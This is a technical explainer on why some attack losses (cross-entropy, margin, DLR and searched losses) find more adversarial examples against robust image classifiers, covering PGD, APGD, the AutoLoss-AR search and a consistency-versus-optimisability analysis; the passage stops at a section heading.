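# Why some attack losses find more adversarial examples than others: agreement with the 0-1 loss and ease of optimisation

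## Attack losses, attack algorithms and the two places where strength is lost

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, even though it labels the original correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out such inputs for neural networks. They also show how small the change can be by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel to make Inception v3, a large image classifier, mislabel images.

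Researchers measure a classifier's resistance by attacking it and counting the images it still classifies correctly. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists near that image or the attack missed it. Such misses can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several published defences with a different search method, and one defence's accuracy under attack fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0%.

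Attacks differ in the search algorithm they use and in the loss they try to increase. Carlini and Wagner found that the choice of loss alone can greatly change an attack's success.

### What the attacker may change, and what counts as success

The attacker starts from a clean (unperturbed) image x and may move to any point in the perturbation ball, the set of inputs within a fixed distance ε of x. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. A common setting for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, is L∞ with ε = 8/255, so the attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and full intensity.

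For each input, the network computes one raw score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K. The softmax function turns these into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted class has both the largest logit and the largest probability.

The 0-1 loss is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. An attacker wants a point in the ball where the loss is 1, but a gradient method can't search for one directly. Almost every input has a small neighbourhood in which the predicted class stays the same, so the loss is constant there and its gradient is zero. At the boundary between the correct class and another, the loss jumps and has no derivative. The gradient at the clean input so gives no information about where the nearest error is. Attacks therefore usually maximise a differentiable substitute, the attack loss, and then check whether the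 resulting point is misclassified.

### Three attack losses

Write y for the true class. Cross-entropy (CE), the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, compares the true class with its strongest rival:

margin = max over i ≠ y of z_i, minus z_y.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Sort the logits from largest to smallest and call the largest z_(1) and the third-largest z_(3). Then

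DLR = margin / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where the division makes the loss immune to a rescaling of all the logits.

Suppose a three-class classifier outputs the logits (2, 1, −1) and the first class is the true one. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 0.368, which sum to 10.475, so the softmax probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. CE is −log 0.705, or 0.349. The margin is 1 − 2 = −1. DLR divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which is 3, so DLR is −1/3. The table adds two other logit vectors.

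| Logits (true class first) | 0-1 loss | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.349 | −1 | −0.333 |
| (4, 2, −2) | 0 | 0.129 | −2 | −0.333 |
| (1, 2, −1) | 1 | 1.349 | 1 | 0.333 |

The margin and DLR are positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. CE is never negative, and its value has no such fixed reading.

The three losses also differ in how they weigh the logits. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) derives the gradients of the CE and margin losses. The CE gradient with respect to the logits is the probability vector with 1 subtracted from the true class, here about (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035). An attacker who follows it lowers the true logit and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The margin gradient is (−1, 1, 0), which gives the third class no weight. Differentiating DLR at the same point gives (−0.222,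 0.333, −0.111), which lowers the third logit as well, because a wider gap in the denominator brings a negative ratio closer to zero. Backpropagating these vectors to the pixels generally gives different directions.

### One step of PGD, and what APGD changes

The standard way to climb an attack loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name goes uphill here. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L∞ version as

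x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where L is the attack loss, α the step size and Π the projection back into the ball. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes PGD with CE or the margin loss as a canonical attack.

Suppose an image has two pixels with clean values (0.50, 0.50), and an attack starts there with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02. If the gradient of the attack loss at that point is (0.8, −0.001), the sign operation replaces it with (1, −1), and the first step leads to (0.52, 0.48). Both pixels move equally far, although one derivative is 800 times the other in magnitude, because the L∞ norm limits each pixel separately and changing one pixel less would not allow the other to change more. If the signs are the same at the new point, the second step reaches (0.54, 0.46), which is outside the ball, so the projection moves the pixels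 back to (0.53, 0.47). Attackers also clip pixel values to the valid range from 0 to 1. A pixel whose derivative is exactly zero does not move in that step, because the sign of zero is zero.

Mądry and colleagues repeat the procedure from random starting points in the ball because the attack loss can have many local maxima. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the clean input. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong evaluation may need thousands of iterations.

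Croce and Hein object to PGD's fixed step size. In their runs, the loss levelled off after a few iterations at a value that depended on the step size, and more iterations did little to help. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a large step, 2ε, and checks at set iterations whether to halve it. With a budget of 100 iterations, the checks come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. APGD also uses momentum, adding 0.75 times the ordinary PGD move to 0.25 times the previous displacement at each update. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

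Croce and Hein ran PGD and APGD with all three losses on 43 models designed for L∞ robustness. The figures below are average robust accuracies. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly after the attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Algorithm | CE | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

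Replacing PGD with APGD gains one or two points, while replacing CE with either of the other losses gains between four and five and a half. The average includes some models with gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. On models trained for L2 robustness, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses. Still, on the L∞ models, changing the loss mattered more than improving the algorithm.

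### Three risks and two gaps

*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (Xia, Li and Li, 2021) defines three quantities to show where a weak attack misses adversarial examples. Each is a share of inputs drawn from the data.

- R, the true adversarial risk, is the share of inputs whose perturbation ball contains at least one point that the classifier gets wrong.
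- R' is the share for which the classifier is wrong at the exact maximiser of the attack loss, the point of the ball where that loss is highest.
- R'' is the share for which the classifier is wrong at the point that a particular algorithm returns.

Usually only R'' can be measured in practice, and robust accuracy is 1 − R''. Computing R would require maximising the 0-1 loss over the ball, and computing R' would require finding the global maximum of a complicated function of thousands of variables.

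The gap R − R' depends only on the loss and the model. It is zero if, whenever the ball contains an error, the point with the highest attack loss is also an error. This condition concerns local consistency, which is the agreement inside the ball between where the attack loss is high and where the 0-1 loss is 1. The gap can be nonzero: *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which the exact maximiser of CE is classified correctly even though the ball contains an adversarial example.

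The gap R' − R'' also depends on the algorithm. It concerns optimisability, meaning how reliably a given gradient method reaches high values of the attack loss in a given number of steps. Xia and colleagues point out that the choice of loss affects both gaps, and in the same paper they use a program to search for losses that would shrink the sum of the two.

"Consistency" has an older meaning in learning theory that is easy to confuse with the one used here. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) defines a training loss as consistent if any sequence of models that drives the average loss to its minimum also drives the classification error to its minimum. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) warn that the classical theorems do not apply to attacks, because an attack varies the input rather than the model. Their paper has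 an earlier version of the same decomposition, with an extra first term for the difference between "looks the same to a person" and "lies in the ball". Uesato and colleagues had worked with the total alone, which they called the model's obscurity to an adversary.

The definitions don't allow us to treat the two gaps as losses of strength that add up to the whole. R is at least as large as both R' and R'', because any error that an attack finds proves that the ball contains one, but either R' or R'' can be the larger of the two. Suppose that the attack loss rises along a search path all the way to the edge of the ball, while the classifier errs only between 40% and 70% of the distance. The exact maximiser is at the edge and is not adversarial, but a search that runs out of steps at 60% returns an adversarial point. The poorer optimiser is the better attack for this input, and giving it enough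 steps to reach the edge would make it fail. An attack that checks the prediction after every step and keeps any error it finds would benefit from such regions even more often.

For example, suppose 50 out of 100 images have an adversarial example in the ball, so R is 0.50. The exact maximiser is adversarial for 45 of these, so R' is 0.45. PGD succeeds on 42 of those 45 and on 4 of the 5 that the exact maximiser misses, so R'' is 0.46. The first gap is 5 points and the second is minus 1, even though PGD failed on three images where a perfect search would have succeeded. A small or negative second gap therefore doesn't prove that the loss was easy to maximise.

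Comparing two attack losses A and B on one model with one algorithm removes R from the account, because R depends on neither loss:

R''_B − R''_A = (R'_B − R'_A) + [(R''_B − R'_B) − (R''_A − R'_A)].

Experiments report the left side. The first term on the right is the difference in R', which depends on consistency, and the bracket is the amount the search adds or subtracts. A lower robust accuracy for B determines the sum of these two terms but not how much each contributes.

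### Changes to a loss that leave the attack unchanged

Some losses look different on paper and give the same attack. Let g be a differentiable function with a positive derivative everywhere, and define a new loss M = g(L). By the chain rule,

∇M(x) = g'(L(x)) · ∇L(x).

At each input, the gradient of M is the gradient of L times a positive number. This number may vary between inputs, but it is the same for every pixel, so the signs of the derivatives do not change. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* uses the same argument for a constant factor. In exact arithmetic, PGD with sign steps therefore follows the same path on M as on L when the starting point and step size are the same, so R'' is equal for both. R' is also equal because applying an increasing function to a loss does not move its maximiser.

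The result extends to APGD. Its rules for halving the step and choosing the best point depend only on whether one loss value is larger than or equal to another, and g preserves these comparisons. Its momentum acts on positions and does not store gradients. The result does not cover optimisers that average gradients over several steps, such as Adam, which Uesato and colleagues used, because the positive factor can change along the path and so change the weight of each step in the average.

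The most useful example involves CE. Minus the true-class probability is −p_y = −exp(−CE), an increasing function of CE with derivative p_y, so maximising it with sign-based PGD is the same as running the CE attack. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form for a family of losses with a parameter q, in which the gradient is the CE gradient times p_y raised to the power 1 − q. Setting q = 0 gives the loss 1 − p_y, and q approaching 1 gives back CE. The invariance does not extend to the paper's own application, semantic segmentation, where the network labels every pixel and the attacker adds up one loss per pixel. Each term then has its own factor, which shifts the balance between the terms and changes the direction of the total gradient. An ordinary classifier makes one prediction per image, so there is only one factor and the direction stays the same.

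With two classes, CE equals log(1 + exp(margin)), so CE and the margin loss are also the same attack. With three or more classes, they differ. The logits (2, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 1) have the same margin, −1, but CE is 0.349 for the first and 0.551 for the second, so neither loss can be an increasing function of the other. The same is true of DLR and the margin loss, because the first two rows of the earlier table have equal DLR values but different margins. CE, margin and DLR are therefore three distinct attacks on any classifier with at least three classes, and a change of scale alone can't explain the differences in their robust accuracy.

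### Two limiting cases

The 0-1 loss is perfectly consistent when used as an attack loss. If the ball contains an adversarial point, any point that maximises the loss is adversarial, so R' = R. But its gradient is zero at almost every input, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. If PGD starts at the clean input, R'' is the classifier's ordinary error rate, and all the lost strength is in the second gap.

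If the attack loss is the linear function w · x, with w chosen without looking at the classifier, its gradient is w everywhere. One sign step of size ε from the clean input therefore reaches the exact maximum over an L∞ ball. The fast gradient sign method is the exact attack on logistic regression for the same reason, a result that *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) re-derives. With the linear loss, R'' = R' and the second gap is zero. But the attack adds the same faint pattern to every image, whatever the classifier computes, so it succeeds only by luck, and nearly all the strength is lost in the first gap.

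An attack loss must, to some degree, both agree with the 0-1 loss and be easy to optimise. CE, margin and DLR all do so well enough to find many adversarial examples, but it is still unclear which property explains the differences between them.

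## The loss-search experiment that proposed both explanations

Xia and colleagues proposed both explanations after running an automated search for better attack losses. Their paper, which defines R, R' and R'', was first posted in November 2021 and later revised. It describes AutoLoss-AR (AR stands for adversarial risk), a program that assembles attack losses from arithmetic operations and keeps the ones that fool a classifier most often. The program's best losses beat CE, the margin loss and DLR on every model the researchers attacked. The search didn't rely on any theory of what makes a loss good, so the researchers had to work out afterwards why these losses did better.

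AutoLoss-AR adapts AutoLoss-Zero, an earlier framework that searches for training losses. Xia and colleagues call AutoLoss-AR the first method to search for attack losses, which is true only in a narrow sense. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), which appeared nine months earlier, presents a tool that searches over loss functions and other parts of an attack. That tool combines components supplied by experts, whereas AutoLoss-AR constructs the loss formula itself.

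### How the program builds and scores a loss

Each candidate loss is an expression tree. Its leaves can be the logits z, the constants 0 and 1, and the label q, a list with a 1 in the position of the true class and a 0 everywhere else. Every other node applies one of twelve operations. Nine work on each entry separately: addition, multiplication, negation, absolute value, reciprocal, square root, square, exponential and logarithm. The other three, maximum, sum and softmax, work across the classes. If the tree returns one number per class, the program adds these numbers to get the loss for the image.

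The program could find CE by taking the softmax of z, then the logarithm, multiplying by −q and summing over the classes. It could also find the margin loss by subtracting a large multiple of q from z, taking the maximum, which then excludes the true class, and subtracting the true-class logit, which is the sum of q · z. DLR has no obvious short form, because it needs the third-largest logit and none of the twelve operations sorts.

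The program searches by genetic programming, which imitates breeding and selection:

1. It generates 100 random trees, each at most 25 levels deep.
2. It gives each tree a score, called its fitness.
3. It repeatedly draws three trees at random and keeps the fittest of the three.
4. It swaps branches between pairs of the surviving trees with probability 0.5 and alters a tree at random with probability 0.3.
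5. It returns to the second step with the new trees, for 50 generations in all.

One search therefore scores at most about 5,000 trees. To score a tree, the program runs ten steps of PGD (PGD-10) on 1,000 images and records R'', the share of images that the model gets wrong at the end. A tree that produces invalid numbers scores 0. A final evaluation with 100 steps on 10,000 images needs a hundred times as many gradients, which would be too many to compute for every tree in the search.

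Since R is the same for every loss, the loss with the highest R'' leaves the smallest total gap R − R''. But the score, like any robust accuracy, doesn't separate the two parts of that gap. Suppose R is 0.50 and two candidates both reach an R'' of 0.46. The first has an R' of 0.50, so its exact maximiser would find every adversarial example, and PGD misses four percentage points of them. The second has an R' of 0.46, so its exact maximiser would already miss those four points, and PGD loses nothing further. Both candidates have the same fitness and the same chance of surviving. The search also adapts its losses to one optimiser, so a loss can win because it suits ten steps of PGD.

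The small number of images adds noise to the fitness scores. One extra success among 1,000 images raises fitness by 0.1 percentage points, and the search's final improvements were between 0.2 and 1.6 points. If those gains were the same on the search images, the winning losses were ahead by only 2 to 16 images. With thousands of candidates, some will score higher by luck.

### Ten models, each with its own search

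Xia and colleagues took all their models from *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a public collection of robust classifiers with standardised test results. All were adversarially trained, meaning that they learned from adversarial examples generated during training. The table labels each model by the first author and year of the work it comes from. CIFAR-100 is a benchmark like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

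The program searched for losses directly on each of ten models. Xia and colleagues then ran 100 steps of PGD (PGD-100) with the best loss on the entire test set. They compared this attack with five that use handcrafted losses: PGD-100 with CE or the margin loss, and 100 steps of APGD (APGD-100) with CE, the margin loss or DLR. The third column shows the lowest robust accuracy among those five attacks.

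| Model | Data and ball | Best handcrafted loss | Searched loss | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addepalli2021 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 51.70% | 51.31% | 0.39 |
| Cui2021 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 53.75% | 52.79% | 0.96 |
| Huang2020 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 53.95% | 53.10% | 0.85 |
| Sehwag2021 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 56.37% | 54.76% | 1.61 |
| Wu2020 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 56.80% | 56.32% | 0.48 |
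| Zhang2019 | CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 53.54% | 52.94% | 0.60 |
| Sehwag2021 | CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 74.09% | 73.48% | 0.61 |
| Wu2020 | CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 73.91% | 73.69% | 0.22 |
| Addepalli2021 | CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 27.95% | 27.36% | 0.59 |
| Cui2021 | CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 28.10% | 27.16% | 0.94 |

The searched loss beat the handcrafted losses on all ten models, but a single search did not reliably find a loss that did so. Xia and colleagues repeated the search 15 times on each of the six CIFAR-10 models with an L∞ ball. Depending on the model, between 8 and 12 of the 15 runs found a loss that beat the best handcrafted one, for a total of 65 successes in 90 runs.

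The paper doesn't say where the 1,000 search images came from. If they came from the test set, a tenth of the images in the final evaluation were also used to choose the loss, which would make it look better than it is. This overlap could not plausibly explain the largest gains. The gain of 1.61 points on Sehwag2021 is 161 images out of 10,000. For the overlap alone to produce it, the searched loss would have to be 16 points better on the search images and no better on the rest. The gain of 0.22 points on the L2 version of Wu2020 is only 22 images, so the overlap could matter there.

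### The five formulas

Xia and colleagues simplified the best trees and extracted five readable losses, which they named BS1 to BS5, for "best-searched". With z for the logits and max for the largest entry of a list, BS1, BS2 and BS5 are

- BS1 = exp(10 · softmax(z) / max(softmax(z)))
- BS2 = exp(−max(softmax(z + 2 · softmax(5z))))
- BS5 = exp(−max(softmax(exp(softmax(exp(z) + z) + 1) + z) + 1))

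BS3 and BS4 also use the label q. One of them is a squared difference and the other is a product:

- (softmax(softmax(2z) + z − q) − q)²
- softmax(−softmax(exp(z) · 2z)) · (softmax(2z) + 2q)

BS1 divides every probability by the largest one, so the most probable class always contributes exp(10), or about 22,026, to the sum over the classes. Every other class contributes more as its probability approaches the largest. With the logits (2, 1, −1), the second class contributes only about 40, but it would also contribute 22,026 if its probability equalled the first's. An attacker who maximises BS1 is therefore mostly bringing the second-largest probability closer to the largest.

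BS2 and BS5 reduce the largest probability, but they first sharpen the probabilities, which enlarges small leads. For the logits (2, 1, −1), ordinary softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.705, while the inner formula of BS2 gives it 0.945 and that of BS5 gives it 0.996. If the two leading classes tie, as in (1, 1, −1), all three values are between 0.46 and 0.50. Both losses therefore stay low while the leading class is clearly ahead and rise steeply as the second class catches up. None of the three formulas contains the true label, but they work as attacks because the true class is the leading class until the attack succeeds.

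Some operations in these formulas have no effect on the attack. The exponential is an increasing function, so by the invariance result for PGD with sign steps, the outer exponential in BS2 and BS5 does not change the attack. The last "+ 1" in BS5 only multiplies the loss by a constant. The search did not favour trees without these operations, because removing them does not change a tree's fitness.

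The two losses that include a label behave like smoothed step functions. The squared difference resembles the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. It is close to 0 if the classifier is confident and right and close to 2 if it is confident and wrong. When the first class is the true one, the logits (2, 1, −1) give 0.21 and (1, 2, −1) give 1.74. The product behaves the same way on a smaller scale. With ten classes and a very confident classifier, it is about 0.12 for a correct prediction and 0.25 for a wrong one. CE and the margin loss have no upper bound and keep growing as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

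### Results on seven unseen models

A loss that works only on the model for which a program found it would be of little use, since every new model would need its own search. Xia and colleagues therefore ran the five simplified losses on seven CIFAR-10 models that had played no part in the search. Averaging their figures over the seven models, with an L∞ ball of 8/255, gives these robust accuracies:

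| Attack loss | PGD-100 | APGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 56.08% | 56.02% |
| Margin | 54.81% | 54.75% |
| DLR | not run | 55.44% |
| BS1 | 53.63% | 53.60% |
| BS2 | 53.43% | 53.41% |
| BS3 | 53.44% | 53.40% |
| BS4 | 53.51% | 53.48% |
| BS5 | 53.42% | 53.37% |

All five new losses beat the margin loss, the strongest handcrafted loss on average, by more than a point. Their results are within about a quarter of a point of each other, although their formulas look very different. DLR does worse than the margin loss on each of the seven models. It did better in Croce and Hein's average, possibly because that average includes models with gradient masking.

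The new losses kept their advantage with more steps and with a different step-size rule, although the search used only PGD-10. Replacing PGD-100 with APGD-100 changed the robust accuracy under a new loss by at most 0.17 points on any of the seven models. The short budget of ten steps therefore can't be all that explains their success. But this is limited evidence against the optimisation explanation, because both algorithms follow the sign of the gradient, so a region that traps one may well trap the other. Xia and colleagues did not try the losses with a gradient-free search method.

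The losses also transferred to larger balls. Across 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, Xia and colleagues obtained 210 robust accuracies with the new losses, and only 3 were worse than the best handcrafted result. All three were for the model Engstrom2019 at 12/255, and they fell short by at most 0.12 points. The seven models resemble the ten used in the search, since all of them were adversarially trained. The results don't show how the losses perform on models with gradient masking.

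### How many adversarial examples the new losses still miss

RobustBench lists a robust accuracy for each of the seven models under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. Only some of these attacks use the model's gradients, and AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. In the table below, the handcrafted column again shows the best of the five attacks. The next two columns show the lowest robust accuracy that any of the five new losses achieved with each algorithm. The last column gives the remaining difference from AutoAttack as a number of images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

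| Model | Best handcrafted | Best new, PGD-100 | Best new, APGD-100 | AutoAttack | Images still missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon2019 | 60.60% | 59.80% | 59.80% | 59.53% | 27 |
| Engstrom2019 | 51.77% | 50.11% | 50.07% | 49.25% | 82 |
| Hendrycks2019 | 56.39% | 55.17% | 55.13% | 54.92% | 21 |
| Rice2020 | 55.33% | 53.81% | 53.80% | 53.42% | 38 |
| Wang2019 | 58.12% | 57.30% | 57.23% | 56.29% | 94 |
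| Wong2020 | 45.91% | 43.65% | 43.61% | 43.21% | 40 |
| Zhang2020 | 54.50% | 53.74% | 53.72% | 53.51% | 21 |

Over the seven models, the best handcrafted attacks fall short of AutoAttack by 1,249 images and the best new losses by 323, so the new losses close about three quarters of the known gap. Their worst result is on Wang2019, where they close just under half of it. The figures in the last column are minimums, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too. But AutoAttack has the advantage of several attempts at each image, while each new loss was used alone.

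The same comparison helps explain why the search gained so little on the L2 version of Wu2020. The best handcrafted loss was already within 25 images of AutoAttack's figure of 73.66% for that model, and the searched loss came within 3.

The comparison with AutoAttack is misleading for three other models in the first table, Cui2021, Huang2020 and Zhang2019. The searched losses give slightly lower robust accuracies than AutoAttack does on these models, which would mean that one loss had beaten the whole ensemble. But notes on the RobustBench leaderboard give ε = 0.031 for them, while Xia and colleagues used 8/255, or about 0.0314, so their attacks searched a slightly larger ball.

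### The two explanations as Xia and colleagues state them

To find out why the new losses did better, Xia and colleagues drew pictures of the losses around individual images. They used Wong2020, the model on which the new losses had gained most at 8/255. They picked clean images for which an attack with a handcrafted loss had failed and an attack with a searched loss had succeeded. Write x for such an image, x_h for the point that the handcrafted loss led to, and x_s for the adversarial example that the searched loss found. The pictures show the plane of points

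x + α · (x_h − x) + β · (x_s − x),

with α and β each running from 0 to 1. The clean image is at the corner where both are 0. Moving along α leads to the failed attack and moving along β leads to the successful one. For each plane, they plotted the 0-1 loss, CE, the margin loss, BS3 and BS5.

In one picture, the classifier is correct at the point with the highest CE, so even maximising CE perfectly over that plane would have returned a correctly classified image. Xia and colleagues conclude that the searched loss has better local consistency with the 0-1 loss than the handcrafted one. This is a difference in the gap R − R'.

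A second picture shows a handcrafted loss that agrees well with the 0-1 loss. Its values are high where the errors are, but PGD-100 did not reach them. The explanation here is that a gradient method with a fixed budget isn't guaranteed to find the global maximum, and that the searched loss makes an adversarial example easier to reach. This difference belongs to R' − R''.

Xia and colleagues also noticed that BS3 and BS5 look like smooth imitations of the 0-1 loss, and they suggest that this shape may suit PGD better. The shape could equally support the first explanation, because a loss that closely imitates the 0-1 loss will tend to be high in the same places.

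Xia and colleagues first write that there "may be two reasons" for the better results, and they introduce the remark about shape with "perhaps". In the conclusion, they say without hedging that they have identified two reasons. Both statements rest on the same evidence, a few pictures from one model, each showing a flat slice through a space of thousands of dimensions. On Wong2020, the best new loss broke 230 more images than the best handcrafted attack, but they do not count how many of these fit each explanation.

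## The case for consistency: the highest loss need not be a misclassification

Maximising CE lowers the probability of the true class, but the classifier makes a mistake only if another class becomes more probable than the true one. CE can be high at a correctly classified point if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many classes. On the consistency view, CE attacks miss adversarial examples because they lead to such points, which better losses avoid.

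If this view is right, a better search can't fix a CE attack, because even a perfect search would return the wrong point. In Croce and Hein's averages, changing the loss lowered robust accuracy far more than improving the algorithm did, which fits this view well. The view also rests on a fact that can be proved without experiments. With three or more classes, CE can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one, which can't happen with the margin loss.

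### Three meanings of consistency

It is easy to mix up three properties that an attack loss can have inside the perturbation ball:

- **Maximiser consistency.** Whenever the ball contains an adversarial point, every point with the highest loss is adversarial. If this holds for every image, R' equals R.
- **Threshold consistency.** There is a fixed number such that the loss is above it at every misclassified point and at or below it at every correctly classified point.
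- **Visual resemblance.** A plot of the loss looks like the 0-1 loss, with a low plateau where the classifier is right and a high plateau where it is wrong.

Threshold consistency implies maximiser consistency. If the ball contains an adversarial point, the loss there is above the threshold. The highest loss in the ball is therefore also above the threshold, so the point that attains it must be misclassified. The converse is false, because a loss can rank some pairs of points wrongly and still be highest at a misclassified point.

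The margin loss and DLR have threshold consistency, with a threshold of zero, because both are positive exactly when the classifier is wrong (DLR is undefined if the three largest logits are equal). Both therefore also have maximiser consistency, for any model and any ball size.

This result supports the consistency argument against CE, but it also shows that consistency can't explain every difference between losses. For the margin loss, the gap R − R' is zero, so any adversarial examples a margin attack misses are due to the search alone. The losses BS1 to BS5 from the loss-search experiment still beat the margin loss by more than a point on average. This advantage can't come from a higher R', because the margin loss's R' already equals R, the maximum for any loss.

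Three of those losses, BS1, BS2 and BS5, don't even have threshold consistency. They don't use the label, so swapping the two largest logits leaves their values unchanged. For example, each loss has the same value for the logits (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, −1), although if the first class is correct, the classifier is right only in the first case.

Visual resemblance neither implies the other two properties nor follows from them. A plot of the margin loss usually shows slopes rather than plateaus. The function 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · margin)) looks almost exactly like a step, but it is an increasing function of the margin, so in exact arithmetic it gives the same PGD attack as the margin loss. A surface could also look like a perfect step but have a narrow spike over a correctly classified point, and that point would then be its maximiser.

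### The CE values that leave the outcome open

Let m_i = z_i − z_y be the margin of rival class i over the true class y. The margin loss is the largest of these K − 1 numbers, where K is the number of classes. CE depends on all of them:

CE = log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(m_i)).

If the classifier is wrong, at least one m_i is positive, so the sum is greater than 1 and CE is greater than ln 2. If the classifier is right, no m_i is positive, so the sum is at most K − 1 and CE is at most ln K. A CE value up to ln 2 therefore guarantees a correct prediction, and a value above ln K guarantees an error. Values in between can occur with either a correct or an incorrect prediction. Equivalently, the prediction must be correct if the true class has probability above 1/2, and must be wrong if that probability is below 1/K.

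For ten classes, this band runs from 0.693 to 2.303. For two classes, CE is an increasing function of the margin, so the band vanishes and both ends are 0.693.

The band shows that CE lacks threshold consistency whenever K is at least 3, but its maximiser may still be adversarial. Suppose that the highest margin anywhere in the ball is M, with M > 0, so that an adversarial example exists. At the point with that margin, CE is at least ln(1 + exp(M)). Now suppose that the exact maximiser of CE is correctly classified. CE is then at most ln K there, and it is also at least as high as at the point with margin M. Hence

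ln(1 + exp(M)) ≤ ln K, which gives M ≤ ln(K − 1).

An exact CE attack can only miss if the best reachable margin is no larger than this.

| Classes | CE values that leave the outcome open | Largest M at which exact CE can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.693 to 1.099 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.693 to 2.303 | 2.197 |
| 100 | 0.693 to 4.605 | 4.595 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 to 6.908 | 6.907 |

Misses close to the limit are unlikely. At the correctly classified maximiser, the terms exp(m_i) must add up to at least exp(M), and each is at most 1. This requires at least exp(M) rivals, and if there are only that many, all of them must be almost level with the true class. For M = 2, that means at least eight of the nine rivals on CIFAR-10, whereas two are enough for M = 0.5.

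Maximising CE exactly can therefore fail on models where the attacker can push a rival class only slightly ahead of the true class. This is true of many images on adversarially trained models, because the training is meant to stop the outputs from changing much inside the ball. If the attacker can reach a margin of 10, maximising CE exactly always finds a misclassification with a thousand classes or fewer. More classes make the problem worse, and so does a smaller logit scale. Dividing all logits by 10 changes no prediction, but it reduces a safe margin of 10 to 1.

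### CE raises all the rivals at once

Differentiating CE with respect to the image gives

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇m_i.

The CE gradient is a sum of the margin gradients for all the wrong classes, each weighted by that class's probability, whereas the margin loss uses only the gradient for the highest-scoring wrong class. A CE attack can therefore use up its limited perturbation on wrong classes whose scores cannot exceed the true class's score.

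Xia and colleagues, in their paper of January 2021, give a small example with three classes and two inputs, a and b. The classifier is linear, and class 0 is the true one:

- z_0 = 0.2a + 0.8b
- z_1 = 0.9a + 0.4b
- z_2 = 0.3a + 0.9b

The rival margins are m_1 = 0.7a − 0.4b and m_2 = 0.1a + 0.1b. The paper's plots of CE and the 0-1 loss over the input square show that the two losses can have different maximisers. The ball around the clean point (−0.5, 0), in which the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, shows why.

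At the clean point, m_1 is −0.35 and m_2 is −0.05, so class 2 is the closer of the two to being predicted, with probability 0.358 against 0.265 for class 1. But the gradient of m_1 is (0.7, −0.4), much larger than the (0.1, 0.1) of m_2, and it dominates their probability-weighted sum, the CE gradient, which is about (0.22, −0.07). A sign step on CE therefore increases a and decreases b, while a sign step on the margin loss increases both.

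| Point | m_1 | m_2 | CE | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean point (−0.5, 0) | −0.35 | −0.05 | 0.977 | right |
| After the CE step (−0.2, −0.3) | −0.02 | −0.05 | 1.076 | right |
| After the margin step (−0.2, 0.3) | −0.26 | 0.01 | 1.023 | wrong |

CE is a convex function of the inputs here, so its maximum over the square ball lies at a corner, and the highest corner is (−0.2, −0.3). The CE attack reaches this exact maximum in one step, but the point is not misclassified. Class 1 gets much closer to the true class but can't overtake it anywhere in this ball, while class 2 needed only a small increase to do so. The search was easy for both attacks, so the difference in their results is due entirely to R − R'.

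### Gradient traps and the test with 22 losses

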